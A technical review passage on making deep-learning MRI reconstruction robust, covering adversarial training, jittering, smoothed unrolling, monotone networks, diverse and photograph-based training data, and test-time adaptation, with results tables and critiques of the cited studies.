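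Researchers can often detect zero-padding from a faint border around the k-space data and crop it. Lost coil and phase information is harder to restore, but *Synthesizing Complex-Valued Multicoil MRI Data from Magnitude-Only Images* describes an attempt to generate it artificially. Variational networks trained on the synthetic data made slightly more errors at 4x and 8x acceleration than networks trained on real k-space data, with more errors in fine detail at 8x.

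Finished images can still be useful for training if the test uses raw data. Nagler and colleagues trained their small diffusion model only on finished images but tested it on the original multi-coil measurements, so the kind of hidden processing that Shimron and colleagues describe does not inflate their scores.

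## Making networks resist perturbations

Developers can make a network less sensitive to small disturbances by changing how they train it, how they run it, or which weights they allow. The inequality between accuracy and stability limits all of these methods. Where the scanner barely records a detail, a network that responds less to disturbances also recovers less of it.

### Training on worst-case perturbations

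Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce the average error over the training scans. Adversarial training instead reduces the error under the most harmful perturbation of each scan. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the average over all training scans of

max ‖f_θ(y + e) − x‖² subject to ‖e‖ ≤ ε ‖y‖

where x is the true image and y its k-space data. To find the maximum, the software keeps the weights fixed and searches for e, as in an attack. It then keeps e fixed and changes the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed scan. The new weights have different weak points, so the software must repeat the search throughout training. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, report that this multiplies the cost of training by the number of ascent steps in the search. With ten steps, a day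 of training becomes about ten days.

Raj, Bresler and Li (2020) made an early attempt to avoid this problem in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*. They trained a second network to produce a harmful perturbation for each set of measurements, while the reconstruction network learned to withstand it. They perturbed the measurements rather than the image, partly because this also covers errors in the forward model. If the scanner's true forward model is A + B and the software uses A, the measurements of an image x contain an extra term Bx, which acts like a perturbation.

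Raj and colleagues derived the exact best weights for a simplified case in which the network is linear and all images share a single perturbation. Suppose a scanner measures one pixel at full strength and another at a tenth of its strength, and both pixels vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The exact inverse multiplies the second reading by 10, so a perturbation of 0.2 in that reading causes an error of 2. A network trained adversarially against perturbations of this size, with equal weight on clean and perturbed data, multiplies the reading by only 3.3, so the perturbation adds an error of 0.67. But even without a perturbation, this network reconstructs the second pixel at a third of its true value.

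In their experiments with deeper networks, however, adversarial training lowered the worst-case error without raising the error on clean data. They reconstructed small images of handwritten digits and faces, using 8% to 13% as many measurements as image values. They tested each network with a new gradient search against it instead of reusing the perturbations from training, so the attack was adapted to the defence. But they did not test MRI, where adversarial training can considerably reduce accuracy on clean data.

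Jia, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations*, measured that drawback with MoDL on multi-coil knee scans from fastMRI. In the table, error means squared error divided by the squared length of the reference image.

| Training | Error, unchanged | SSIM, unchanged | Error, perturbed | SSIM, perturbed | Error, transformed | SSIM, transformed |
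|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0013 | 0.944 | 0.495 | 0.439 | 0.682 | 0.758 |
| Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.896 | 0.005 | 0.822 | 0.129 | 0.793 |
| Adversarial, plus transformed images | 0.0030 | 0.892 | 0.006 | 0.814 | 0.021 | 0.837 |

Adversarial training reduced the error under attack almost a hundredfold but doubled the error on unchanged scans. The drop in SSIM, 0.048, is almost twice the difference between the U-Net and VarNet in the published fastMRI scores at 4x acceleration, though Jia and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight. A hospital would have to accept this loss on every scan to protect against perturbations that may be very rare.

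They also attacked each trained network directly, using 20 rounds instead of the 10 used in training. But they limited the perturbation to the same size as in training, so the results do not show how well the networks resist larger ones.

### Rotated and cut-out images

The last two columns of the table show results for changes that were not optimised to do harm. Jia and colleagues rotated the zero-filled image by 180 degrees, blanked out a random patch, or replaced a patch with a piece of another image. They compared the network's output with the reference image changed in the same way. The only rotation they specify is this half turn, which is the same as flipping the image horizontally and vertically, although they describe deep networks as vulnerable even to small transformations.

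The large errors after ordinary training probably overstate the danger to patients, because a scanner would not produce these inputs. When a patient turns, the coils stay where they are, so the new zero-filled image differs from a rotated version of the old one. Blanking out a patch of the zero-filled image also leaves displaced copies of the missing tissue elsewhere. For small rotations, the simulations by Morshuis and colleagues are better evidence, because the simulations rotate the patient before undersampling.

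Adversarial training alone gave only partial protection against these transformations, leaving the error about 48 times as large as on unchanged scans. Adding transformed images to the training data reduced the error much further, but the test used the same kinds of transformation as the training.

### Adding random noise during training

Jittering replaces the search for harmful perturbations with random noise. At each training step, the software adds fresh Gaussian noise to the measurements and trains the network to return the clean image. This takes hardly more computation than ordinary training.

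Jittering helps even though little of any random noise vector lies along the most harmful direction. Over many training steps, the noise covers every direction, so a network that strongly amplifies one of them makes larger errors on average. A formula from Krainovic and colleagues can be applied to the example with one weakly measured pixel. Jittering with a noise variance of 0.02 then multiplies the weak reading by 3.3, the same factor as adversarial training. It also multiplies the strong reading by 0.98, which slightly dims a pixel that needed no protection.

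Krainovic and colleagues proved that jittering can be as good as adversarial training for linear denoising. Here, the software receives a complete but noisy signal, and every true signal is a combination of a limited set of patterns. The most robust linear method keeps only those patterns and shrinks the result towards zero. With the right amount of noise, jittering leads to the same method. For incomplete or uneven measurements, they only conjectured a formula for the best robust method and checked it numerically. The formula indicates that jittering is usually slightly worse.

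The same theory can be used to calculate how much robustness raises the ordinary error. Suppose the signal has an energy of 1 and the noise within the patterns has an energy of 0.01. Preparing a denoiser for perturbations with a quarter of the signal's energy raises the ordinary squared error by a third, from 0.0099 to 0.0132, but lowers the worst-case error by only about 4%. The gain is small because a denoiser receives complete data and does not need to amplify anything. MRI reconstruction has more room for improvement because the network has to recover details that left only a weak trace in the data.

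Krainovic and colleagues then trained U-Nets to denoise photographs, to deblur them, and to reconstruct single-coil fastMRI knees at 4x acceleration. For denoising, jittering was as robust as adversarial training and gave lower errors on unperturbed images. For deblurring and MRI, it clearly improved on ordinary training but was less robust than adversarial training. It also tended to produce smoother images, which could make a small, faint lesion harder to see.

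A jittered or adversarially trained network has no extra random step when it runs, so a gradient search on the trained network automatically takes the defence into account. Krainovic and colleagues tested all their networks this way.

Jittering works well only if developers choose a noise level that suits the perturbations they want the network to resist. Krainovic and colleagues used validation data to choose it, and they cite an earlier study in which a deblurring network trained with constant noise levels remained sensitive. They also infer that the slight noise in real training data already makes networks somewhat more robust. This supports Genzel and colleagues' suspicion that training on noiseless data contributed to the instability of some early networks.

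### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, first used for image classifiers, also adds noise when the network runs. The software makes several noisy copies of the input, passes each through the network, and averages the outputs. Two inputs that differ slightly have almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so their averaged outputs should be similar.

The simplest version for MRI makes noisy copies of the k-space data, runs the whole reconstruction on each, and averages the final images. Smoothed unrolling, or *SMUG* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2023), moves the averaging inside MoDL. In each of eight steps, it makes ten noisy copies of the current image, cleans each with MoDL's clean-up network, and averages the results. A single data-consistency step then corrects the average using the original measurements.

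Under attack, SMUG raised MoDL's PSNR from 22.91 to 26.78 dB, while averaging only the final images raised it to 23.69 dB. SMUG hardly improved SSIM, from 0.729 to 0.737, while averaging the final images raised it to 0.763. SMUG thus reduced the pixel error without restoring much of the local structure. On clean data, it lowered PSNR by 0.34 dB.

Liang, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other networks, including VarNet, in *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023). They also added a small network that gives some of the cleaned copies more weight than others, because a plain average can blur detail. For VarNet, the average scores over 64 test images were as follows.

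| Method | PSNR, clean | PSNR, random noise | PSNR, attacked | SSIM, clean | SSIM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarNet | 32.83 | 30.15 | 23.78 | 0.912 | 0.742 |
| Average of final images | 32.58 | 30.67 | 24.56 | 0.904 | 0.771 |
| SMUG | 32.64 | 31.24 | 27.85 | 0.907 | 0.821 |
| Weighted SMUG | 32.78 | 31.43 | 28.26 | 0.909 | 0.831 |

The attack multiplied VarNet's squared error by eight, but weighted SMUG's by less than three. Here SSIM also improved, and accuracy on unperturbed data barely changed. The perturbations are not comparable with those of Darestani and colleagues, because Liang and colleagues limited the change to each k-space value separately, relative to the largest value.

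Adversarially trained MoDL was about as robust as SMUG on brain scans but lost more accuracy on unperturbed scans. The diffusion model ScoreMRI was only slightly worse than SMUG under attack, but it took nearly five minutes per scan, compared with 25 seconds for SMUG. The test may overstate ScoreMRI's robustness, since diffusion models are hard to attack effectively.

SMUG poses a milder version of this problem. Its output depends on random noise, so the gradient changes from one run to the next, and a ten-round search may find perturbations much less harmful than the worst case. A stronger attack would average the gradient over many draws of the noise in each round. Liang and colleagues recomputed the perturbations for every method, which is much fairer than reusing those made for the original network, but they do not mention such averaging. Part of SMUG's advantage could therefore come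 from a weaker attack.

It is also unclear how much of SMUG's benefit comes from averaging. Its clean-up network is first trained to remove noise and then penalised when added noise changes its output, which resembles jittering. Liang and colleagues did not compare SMUG with a network that had been jittered but did no averaging.

They did prove a limit on how far a perturbation can change SMUG's output, but the limit is far too loose for the settings they used. It can grow at each step by a factor of

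2B / (√(2π) σ)

where B is the greatest possible length of a cleaned image and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. In the experiments σ was 0.01. Even if B were only 1, the factor would be about 80, and after eight steps the limit would exceed 10¹⁵. To stop the limit from growing, σ would have to be about 0.8, and in a 320 by 320 image the noise would then be hundreds of times as long as the image itself. The evidence for SMUG therefore rests on the experiments.

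### Building in a limit

A useful guarantee would cover every perturbation up to a given size, including those that no search has found. Pramanik, Zimmerman and Jacob (2022), in *Memory-efficient model-based deep learning with convergence and robustness guarantees*, obtain one by restricting the network itself. Their method, monotone operator learning, repeats its steps until the image stops changing. The final image x then satisfies

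λ A^H (A x − y) + F(x) = 0

where λ weights the data and F is a convolutional network that estimates the noise and artefacts in x. They require that for any two images x and x',

Re⟨x − x', F(x) − F(x')⟩ ≥ m ‖x − x'‖², with m > 0

This means that if the image changes in some direction, F's output must change in the same direction by at least m times as much. F therefore resists every change to the image, including changes in the null space, which the data cannot constrain.

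The limit follows in two steps. Suppose a perturbation e changes the final image from x to x'. Subtracting the two equations for the final images and taking the inner product with x' − x gives

m ‖x' − x‖² ≤ λ ‖A‖ ‖e‖ ‖x' − x‖

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can lengthen an image. Dividing by m ‖x' − x‖ shows that the image changes by at most λ‖A‖/m times the length of e. With λ‖A‖ = 1 and m = 0.1, the network never amplifies a perturbation more than tenfold.

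Classical methods with a smooth, strongly convex penalty (a bowl-shaped function with a single lowest point) satisfy the same condition. A monotone network can also learn rules that do not come from any such penalty, but it is still subject to the accuracy-stability inequality. In the earlier example, a lesion of length 1 changes the data by only 0.01. A network that amplifies changes in the data at most tenfold must then have an error of at least 0.45 on at least one of the two images, with or without the lesion.

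Enforcing the condition reduces accuracy further. In the strict version, Pramanik and colleagues limit the amplification of every layer. Multiplying these limits overestimates the amplification of the whole network, so the network is restricted more than necessary. A second version only estimates the whole network's amplification. It produced better images and withstood adversarial and random noise about as well as the strict version, but the guarantee no longer strictly holds. Heckel and colleagues credit the method with theoretical guarantees and no loss of performance, although the strict guarantee and the better images come from different versions. An earlier paper on the method, *Improved Model based Deep Learning using Monotone Operator Learning (MOL)* (2021), describes the restriction as a trade-off between performance and robustness.

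The method needs about a tenth of the memory of a comparable network with ten unrolled steps, so developers can apply it to three-dimensional scans, but it takes about 2.5 times as much computation.

### Whether training can find a stable network

Even if a stable and accurate network exists for a problem, training may not find it. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen analysed this gap in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022). According to the summary in *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), they proved that no algorithm can compute such networks in a general setting, but that one can under certain conditions. These conditions cover some cases of Fourier imaging from sparse data, a class of problems that includes undersampled MRI.

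*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) contains a related result for classifiers. For many simple problems, training a fixed architecture produces a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though an accurate and stable network exists.

These results do not rule out a stable network for MRI, but they do mean that developers cannot assume ordinary training will produce one.

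### Why stability may not help on a new scanner

A network can be completely stable and still reconstruct images of a new kind of patient incorrectly. In the four-pixel example, a network that has learned to make the first pixel brighter than the third will add that difference for every patient, even if it never amplifies a disturbance. None of the methods above would correct this mistake, because it comes from what the network learned about anatomy.

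Stability should help more when the new scanner mainly adds noise. Wattad and colleagues added noise to a U-Net's training images and gained roughly 0.6 dB on a low-field scanner, but that gain is small compared with the losses a new scanner can cause.

Liang and colleagues varied the amount of data by training MoDL at 4x acceleration and testing it at accelerations from 2x to 8x. SMUG had the highest PSNR at every acceleration not used in training except 2x, where adversarial training was slightly better and ScoreMRI held up best. All the methods scored highest at 4x, so even SMUG, the smoothed network, did worse at 2x, where it received twice as much data. Antun and colleagues had found the same weakness in some of the early networks.

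Krainovic, Jia, Li, Liang and their colleagues all tested their MRI networks on fastMRI scans like those they had trained on, so none of these comparisons involved a new scanner. Robust training might even harm reconstruction at a new hospital. Adding noise during training can make a network worse at recovering features unlike those in its training data, and the new hospital's patients are likely to have such features.

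## Wider training data and adaptation to the new scan

Developers have tried two ways to keep networks accurate on new kinds of scan. They can train a network on a wider range of scans before any hospital uses it, or adjust it to each new scan using the k-space lines the scanner has just measured.

### How much of a low score training can fix

Part of a low score on new scans may come from images that are simply hard to reconstruct. Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, set this part of the problem aside by measuring

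gap = SSIM(trained on Q, tested on Q) − SSIM(trained on P, tested on Q)

where P is the kind of scan in the training set and Q is the new kind. Their U-Net had an SSIM of 0.852 on brains after training on knees and 0.919 after training on brains, so the gap was 0.067. On the hardest fastMRI knee images, it scored only about 0.69, but the gap was 0.0004. Better-matched training data would therefore not have helped.

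Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues also trained U-Nets on mixtures of P and Q. As they added more of Q, accuracy on Q rose while accuracy on P held steady, until the gap had roughly closed. A single network can handle both kinds of scan if it is trained on both. Developers seldom have raw, fully sampled data from every hospital that will use their network, so it matters whether other kinds of scan can substitute for the missing ones.

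### One network for several kinds of scan

Training on a mixture of data could in principle make a network mediocre on every type of data in the mixture. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (Lin and Heckel, 2023) illustrates this with a method that removes noise by multiplying the noisy signal by a fixed factor. If the true values have a variance of 1, the best factor is 0.8 for noise with a variance of 0.25, and 0.5 for noise with a variance of 1. Tuning on an equal mixture of the two gives a factor of about 0.62, which is not the best for either. A more flexible method can avoid this problem by estimating the noise level from the data and choosing the factor to match.

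L1 minimisation resembles the inflexible method. Lin and Heckel tuned it on single-coil knee data by comparing two values of λ, one ten times the other. The larger value worked better for ordinary scans at 3 tesla and the smaller for fat-suppressed scans at 1.5 tesla, but choosing the wrong one lowered SSIM by less than 0.01.

They then tested whether networks behave like the flexible method. They divided the fastMRI scans into knees and brains, into knees with and without fat suppression, and into scans from 1.5 and 3 tesla magnets. For each division, they trained one network on both kinds and a specialist network on each. The joint network was about as accurate as the specialists, even when they halved its training set or made one kind ten times as common as the other. The result held for the U-Net, VarNet and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and computes each output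 patch from all of them.

Training on a mix of acceleration factors also worked. A U-Net trained on fat-suppressed knee scans at 2x, 4x, 8x and 16x scored within 0.001 SSIM of four networks that were each trained at one of those factors. At 3x, which it had not seen in training, it scored 0.912, closing about 40% of the small gap between the best of those four networks (0.906) and a network trained at 3x (0.921).

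### Gains on unfamiliar scans

Lin and Heckel next tested networks on kinds of scan that were missing from the training data. They trained on six kinds of knee scan and tested on brain scans, trained on five kinds of T1 and FLAIR brain scan and tested on T2 brain scans, and trained on 1.5-tesla scans and tested on 3-tesla scans. In each case, they compared training on all the available kinds with training on the single kind that gave the best results on the new scans.

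A better network usually scores higher on both familiar and new scans, so the researchers plotted one score against the other. The networks trained on diverse scans were above the line for networks trained on a single kind, which means that they did better on new scans than their scores on familiar scans would predict. Each kind of scan contributed 2,048 images, so the diverse training sets were also five to seven times as large. Comparing networks with equal scores on familiar scans corrects for some of this advantage, but perhaps not all of it.

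The largest experiment used 413,000 slices from 13 datasets for training and four other datasets for testing at 4x acceleration. All three types of network did significantly better on the new datasets than versions trained only on fastMRI knees or brains, and they lost no accuracy on fastMRI. On side-view brain slices from CC-359, a collection from GE scanners, VarNet did almost as well as a version trained on those slices.

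The test data in that best case was fairly similar to the training data. The 13 training datasets come from eight collections, because slices cut from the same 3D scans in different directions count as separate datasets. The training data included CC-359 slices cut in the other two directions, so the network had already trained on data from the same scanner and possibly the same people. Another test set used a new contrast but came from the same low-field scanner project as one of the training sets. A third contained knee scans from a 3-tesla Siemens scanner with 15 coils, much like fastMRI. The fourth, a Stanford collection of various body parts, is closer to the data a network would receive at a new hospital. Lin and Heckel acknowledge that diverse training often closes only part of the gap.

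They used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to find the most similar training image for each test image. Reconstructions were more accurate when the average similarity was higher. A diverse collection seems to help largely because it is more likely to contain images similar to the new scan.

### Training time and scans of patients

More training can make a network worse on new scans while it still improves on familiar ones. Lin and Heckel trained a U-Net on T2 brain scans for 60 passes through the data and tested it on knee scans during training. Accuracy improved on both until about the 15th pass. After that, the brain score rose slowly and the knee score fell. VarNet and the vision transformer behaved similarly, and a different training algorithm did not prevent the decline. A developer who tests only on familiar scans would therefore train past the best stopping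 point for new scans. Lin and Heckel stopped training their large networks when further gains on fastMRI knees became marginal.

They also asked whether the training data must include images of disease. They trained networks on 4,500 fastMRI brain images labelled normal for age, with or without another 2,500 that showed abnormalities. VarNet's average SSIM within small abnormalities was about 0.948 with either training set. When both versions reconstructed an abnormality poorly, neither was consistently better.

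This is some reassurance for developers who can only scan healthy volunteers, but training and testing used the same scanners and scan types. Average SSIM also does not measure how many lesions disappeared. Lin and Heckel suspect that networks learn local patterns, such as edges and textures, and that lesions consist of patterns also found in healthy tissue.

### More body parts in one collection

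*MosaicMRI* extends these tests beyond brains and knees. Its main set contains 3,096 fully sampled scans of 854 patients, covering the spine, shoulder, hip and other joints, all from one 1.5-tesla Siemens scanner. Its developers trained VarNet at 8x acceleration on the whole collection, on its knee scans alone, or on fastMRI. The results below are in PSNR.

| Training scans | Tested on fastMRI | Tested on all of MosaicMRI | Tested on MosaicMRI knees |
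|---|---|---|---|
| fastMRI | 36.90 | 34.76 | 33.04 |
| All of MosaicMRI | 35.89 | 38.57 | 38.09 |
| MosaicMRI knees | 33.13 | 35.81 | 37.95 |

Adding other body parts to the MosaicMRI training data helped mainly on scans from another dataset. On fastMRI scans, the network trained only on MosaicMRI knees was 3.8 dB behind the one trained on fastMRI, and adding the other body parts cut the gap to 1.0 dB. On MosaicMRI's own knee scans, the improvement was only 0.14 dB.

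The benefit of wider training data also depends on the type of network. Widening the data from one joint to the whole collection improved the U-Net by 0.6 dB on knees and 0.4 dB on shoulders, and a vision transformer by 3.5 and 5.9 dB. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, so they need more data.

The whole collection has many more images than any one joint, so some of the gain could come from quantity. *MosaicMRI* tests this with equal numbers of slices. For fat-suppressed knees, a VarNet trained on 541 fat-suppressed knee slices scored 33.40 dB, and one trained on 541 random slices from the collection scored 32.95 dB. The best result, 33.75 dB, came from the 541 slices, of any body part, that a separate network rated most similar to the target images. For shoulders, the random slices did slightly better than the matching ones, and the most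 similar slices again did best. Variety alone therefore gives little advantage on a known target. Training on slices that resemble the target helps more, even if they show other body parts.

A change in field strength was harder to handle. The collection includes an extra set of 54 scans from a 0.55-tesla scanner, used only for testing. Increasing the 1.5-tesla training data from a tenth of the set to all of it raised VarNet's average on these scans from 28.8 to 29.6 dB and the transformer's from 27.8 to 30.2 dB. These scores are far below those at 1.5 tesla, but low-field scans are also noisier, and without a network trained at 0.55 tesla it is impossible to say how much of the difference training could remove.

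### Training on photographs

If networks mostly learn local patterns and the physics of undersampling, the training images may not need to show the body. Shang and colleagues built their Scalable Inverse Model (SIM) on this idea, training it mainly on simulated MRI scans made from ordinary photographs, which are available in almost unlimited numbers.

The simulation starts by turning a photograph into something like an MRI image. Each MRI pixel is a complex number, so the software uses one colour channel as the real part and another as the imaginary part. Because both channels are positive, the phase would cover only a quarter of the circle, so a further step spreads it over the whole circle. The software also crops, flips and rescales the picture at random.

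The software then simulates a new set of receiver coils for every training example. Each coil's sensitivity is a randomly placed bell-shaped curve with a random slope in its phase. The software multiplies the picture by each sensitivity map, applies a Fourier transform, adds noise at a level drawn from a wide range, and deletes k-space lines. The training target comes from the complete, noisy data because real reference images also contain noise. Removing the varied brightness, the noise in the targets or the random coils did more harm than changing the network.

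The network is a vision transformer without VarNet's sensitivity maps or data-consistency steps. It estimates the aliasing in each coil's zero-filled image and subtracts it, and a fixed root-sum-of-squares step then combines the coil images. The network cuts each 320 by 320 image into 4,096 patches, and every patch can draw on distant ones. This suits aliasing, because the tissue that overlies a given pixel comes from a known distance away. For one spot in a low-field brain scan, Shang and colleagues found that the network drew on patches at the front of the skull at one acceleration and at the back at another. In each case, the tissue aliased onto that spot came from the same location as the patches.

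Better results on new sources required both larger networks and more varied training data. Networks trained on about 1.1 million simulated examples kept improving on real scans from new sources as they grew to 567 million weights, while those trained only on the fastMRI brain scans got worse on new sources as they grew. When Shang and colleagues trained VarNet on the simulated data, it was competitive on fastMRI brains but did worse than the transformer on the new scans.

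### Results on 14 datasets

The version of SIM in the main comparison had 510 million weights. The only real scans in its training data were 70,748 slices from fastMRI brain scans. Shang and colleagues assembled 14 datasets, eight public and six of their own, from seven centres and five manufacturers, with magnets from 0.3 to 7 tesla. One was fastMRI brain, and the other 13 were not in the training data.

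SIM outperformed nine other methods on all eight public test sets of unfamiliar scans. It beat the runner-up by 1.06 to 3.95 dB in PSNR and by 0.008 to 0.045 in SSIM. Its largest fall in PSNR from familiar brains to a new dataset was 5.64 dB, compared with 10.01 dB for VarNet, the best supervised network tested. This means that SIM's squared error grew up to 3.7-fold and VarNet's up to tenfold. A version trained on simulated data alone was only slightly less accurate than SIM on the new scans, so most of SIM's robustness comes from the photographs rather than the real brain scans.

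SIM's remaining drop may be partly because the new images are harder to reconstruct. Measuring the gap as Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues define it would require a network trained on each new dataset.

The size of SIM's lead also depends on the methods it was compared with. The VarNet was trained only on fastMRI brain scans, and the comparison did not include a network trained on a broad collection of real scans, such as Lin and Heckel's. The classical method ran with default settings, although they need adjusting when the scanner changes. The results show that SIM reconstructs new scans much better than networks trained on one hospital's brain scans, but not whether simulated photographs are better training data than an equally broad set of real scans.

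SIM also needs to be trained on the sampling masks it will be used with. When Shang and colleagues left a mask out of training, accuracy on that mask dropped markedly. In the main comparison, every network they trained used the same type of mask in training and testing, so the results cover new scanners and anatomy but not new types of mask. The true acceleration was about 3.2x, which is less demanding than the nominal 4x. Measuring every fourth line of 320 gives 80 lines, and the fully sampled centre adds about 20 more.

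### The reader study of 150 scans

Shang and colleagues then asked two radiologists to judge reconstructions of 150 scans from a hospital that had contributed no data to SIM's training. The scans came from 25 patients in an Alzheimer's disease study and 25 healthy people, each of whom had three types of brain scan. For every scan, the radiologists rated the reference and the images from SIM and VarNet at three accelerations, 1,050 image sets in all. They did not know which method had produced an image, but they could compare it with a labelled reference. This version of SIM had about a billion weights.

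At an acceleration of 3.2, the radiologists rated every SIM image as good enough for diagnosis and gave the top quality score in 95% to 97% of ratings. They never gave VarNet more than 3 out of 5 and considered none of its images diagnostic. At 5.1, the shares of non-diagnostic ratings were as follows.

| Type of scan | VarNet | SIM |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 100% | 4% |
| T2 | 66% | 0% |
| FLAIR | 99% | 1% |

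PSNR and SSIM showed a much smaller difference between the two methods than these ratings did.

The reference images came from scans that the hospital had already accelerated by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6. Shang and colleagues filled in the missing k-space with a classical sparsity-based method, then deleted lines again for the test. Any detail lost in that first step was also missing from the reference images. The classical method also tends to smooth away fine texture, which could make the images easier to reconstruct, much as JPEG compression did in the tests by Shimron and colleagues. The radiologists rated general usability and did not record which lesions they could find, so the study cannot show how often SIM loses a lesion.

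All of this evidence comes from a preprint by SIM's developers. They simulated the acceleration by deleting data, and they say trials on scanners at several centres are still needed. SIM so far handles only two-dimensional slices and produces no phase images, which some types of scan require.

### Training again on the scan itself

Test-time training takes the opposite approach. Instead of preparing for every kind of scan, the software adjusts the network's weights to the scan in front of it. No full image is available to train on at that point, but the measured k-space lines are. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues prepare the network for this by minimising, over the original training scans, the average of

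‖x − f_θ(y)‖₁ / ‖x‖₁ + ‖y − A f_θ(y)‖₁ / ‖y‖₁

The first term compares the reconstruction f_θ(y) with the full image x. The second simulates a scan of the reconstruction and compares the result with the measured data y. It is called self-supervised because it can be computed without x. When a new scan arrives, the software keeps only the second term and continues to adjust the weights θ by gradient descent.

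A network trained on knee scans may leave aliasing in a brain image, and some of that aliasing will be inconsistent with the measured k-space lines. Adjusting the network's weights to reduce this mismatch often improves the unmeasured lines too, because the network uses the same weights for the whole image.

As with an untrained network, the software must stop adapting the network before it starts to fit noise. To decide when, the software sets aside a random part of the measured data and checks how well the network predicts it. The predictions improve while the network is learning the anatomy, but get worse once it starts fitting noise, because the noise in the reserved data is different. The software stops when they get worse. In tests where the full image was known, stopping at this point gave close to the best achievable accuracy.

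The table shows VarNet's SSIM for four changes. The new scans were at 4x acceleration, except in the last row.

| Training scans and new scans | Not adapted | Adapted | Trained on the new kind | Trained on the new kind and adapted | Minutes per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knees, then brains | 0.8717 | 0.9315 | 0.9344 | 0.9322 | 12.9 |
| fastMRI knees, then Stanford knees | 0.7062 | 0.7247 | 0.7442 | 0.7295 | 1.5 |
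| T2 brains, then T1 brains | 0.8744 | 0.9084 | 0.9105 | 0.9110 | 6.5 |
| Knees at 4x, then knees at 2x | 0.8744 | 0.9203 | 0.9224 | 0.9207 | 5.2 |

Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues report that their method closes 87% to 99% of the gap for both VarNet and the U-Net. They calculate this by comparing the gap between the two unadapted networks with the gap between the two adapted ones. For the Stanford knees, this overstates the method's benefit, because the version of VarNet prepared for adaptation and then adapted did worse than ordinary VarNet even when both had trained on Stanford scans (0.7295 compared with 0.7442). Measured against ordinary training on Stanford scans, adaptation recovered only about half of what VarNet had lost. The same calculation gives 94% to 96% for the other three changes.

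The network must be prepared for this adaptation during training. When the researchers adapted an ordinarily trained VarNet in the same way, its SSIM fell from 0.872 to 0.853 on brains and from 0.706 to 0.603 on Stanford knees. The adaptation seemed to erase what the network had learned and start again from an untrained network. A hospital therefore cannot simply add this step to a product whose developer did not plan for it.

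An untrained network in the same test scored 0.905 on brains, better than VarNet without adaptation but worse than VarNet with it. So what VarNet had learned from knees was useful for brains once adaptation had corrected the parts that did not fit.

The method is slow. It takes 12.9 minutes per slice on one graphics processor, so a typical fastMRI brain scan of 16 slices would take almost three and a half hours. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues also tried an earlier method, zero-shot self-supervised learning, which repeatedly splits the measured data and works with an ordinarily trained network. It closed 93% of the gap from knees to brains, compared with 97% for their own method in that comparison, but took almost an hour per slice.

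Adaptation also has theoretical support. In the noise-removal example, a method trained on noise with a variance of 0.25 multiplies the signal by 0.8. If the new noise has a variance of 1, keeping that factor gives an average squared error of 0.68. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a suitable self-supervised loss leads to the correct factor of 0.5, which lowers the error to 0.50. But that loss is designed for a change in noise, and they stress that other changes may need other losses.

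### Diffusion models and a new scan

Diffusion models have a structural advantage when the scanner changes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given the measurements y satisfies

log p(x | y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) + constant

The mask, coil sensitivities and noise level appear only in the first term, which comes from physics. Training supplies only the second term, so one diffusion model can work with many masks. VarNet does not keep the two terms separate, because its clean-up networks learn from images that already contain the artefacts of particular masks.

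A new body part still affects the second term, since a diffusion model trained on knees has learned how probable different knee images are. Developers also tune the first term by choosing how strongly to pull the image towards the data. The method can also depend on how the software prepares the images. When Shang and colleagues ran a published diffusion model called DDS with their own masks and way of combining coils, its accuracy dropped so severely that they went back to its original set-up for their comparison.

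Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation*, try to correct both terms for each new scan. Their method, BiasRecon, leaves the diffusion network's weights unchanged and adjusts fewer than 100 other numbers. The network is a U-Net, and at each connection that passes detail from its first half to its second, BiasRecon splits the signal into low and high frequencies. It multiplies each part by an adjustable number between 0 and 2, which starts at 1 so that the signal is unchanged at first. Liu and colleagues chose this design because the network's deeper layers and low frequencies differed most between kinds of scan, while edges and textures looked much the same.

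BiasRecon repeats three steps as the image emerges from noise:

1. It divides the measured k-space into two parts, reconstructs from one, and adjusts the multipliers so that the result predicts the other.
2. It removes some noise from the image with the adjusted network.
3. It pulls the image towards the measured data, with a strength that it also adjusts for each scan.

The software chooses that strength without a full image by using Stein's unbiased risk estimator, a statistical formula that estimates the error of a denoising method. It adds a tiny random disturbance to the input and measures how much the output changes. A setting that reproduces every disturbance would also reproduce the noise, so a larger change raises the estimated error. The software stops adjusting the strength when the estimate levels off.

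Liu and colleagues trained the diffusion network on fastMRI knees and tested it at 8x acceleration on 300 slices from each of three new sources. BiasRecon scored 1.19 dB higher than DDS on brains, 2.06 dB on Stanford knees and 1.60 dB on hearts. On knees like those used in training, the difference was only 0.12 dB, so almost all the benefit came from handling the change in data. They did not train a diffusion model on the new kinds of scan, so how much of the gap BiasRecon closes is unknown.

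Their results also show that an ordinary diffusion model does not always perform best on a new body part. With evenly spaced lines at 4x, DDS scored 30.99 dB on brains, about 1 dB less than MoDL, which was also trained on knees, but separately for that mask. BiasRecon scored 32.72 dB.

The most informative test switched off parts of the method on Stanford knee scans at 4x acceleration. Without any adaptation, the model scored 30.23 dB. Adjusting only the learned image model raised this to 31.28 dB, while adjusting only the weight given to the measured data raised it to 32.51 dB. Adjusting both raised it to 33.17 dB. On its own, adjusting the data weight gained more than twice as much as adjusting the image model. This may be because Stanford's thin slices are much noisier than fastMRI's.

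### Data, computing time and the risk of fitting noise

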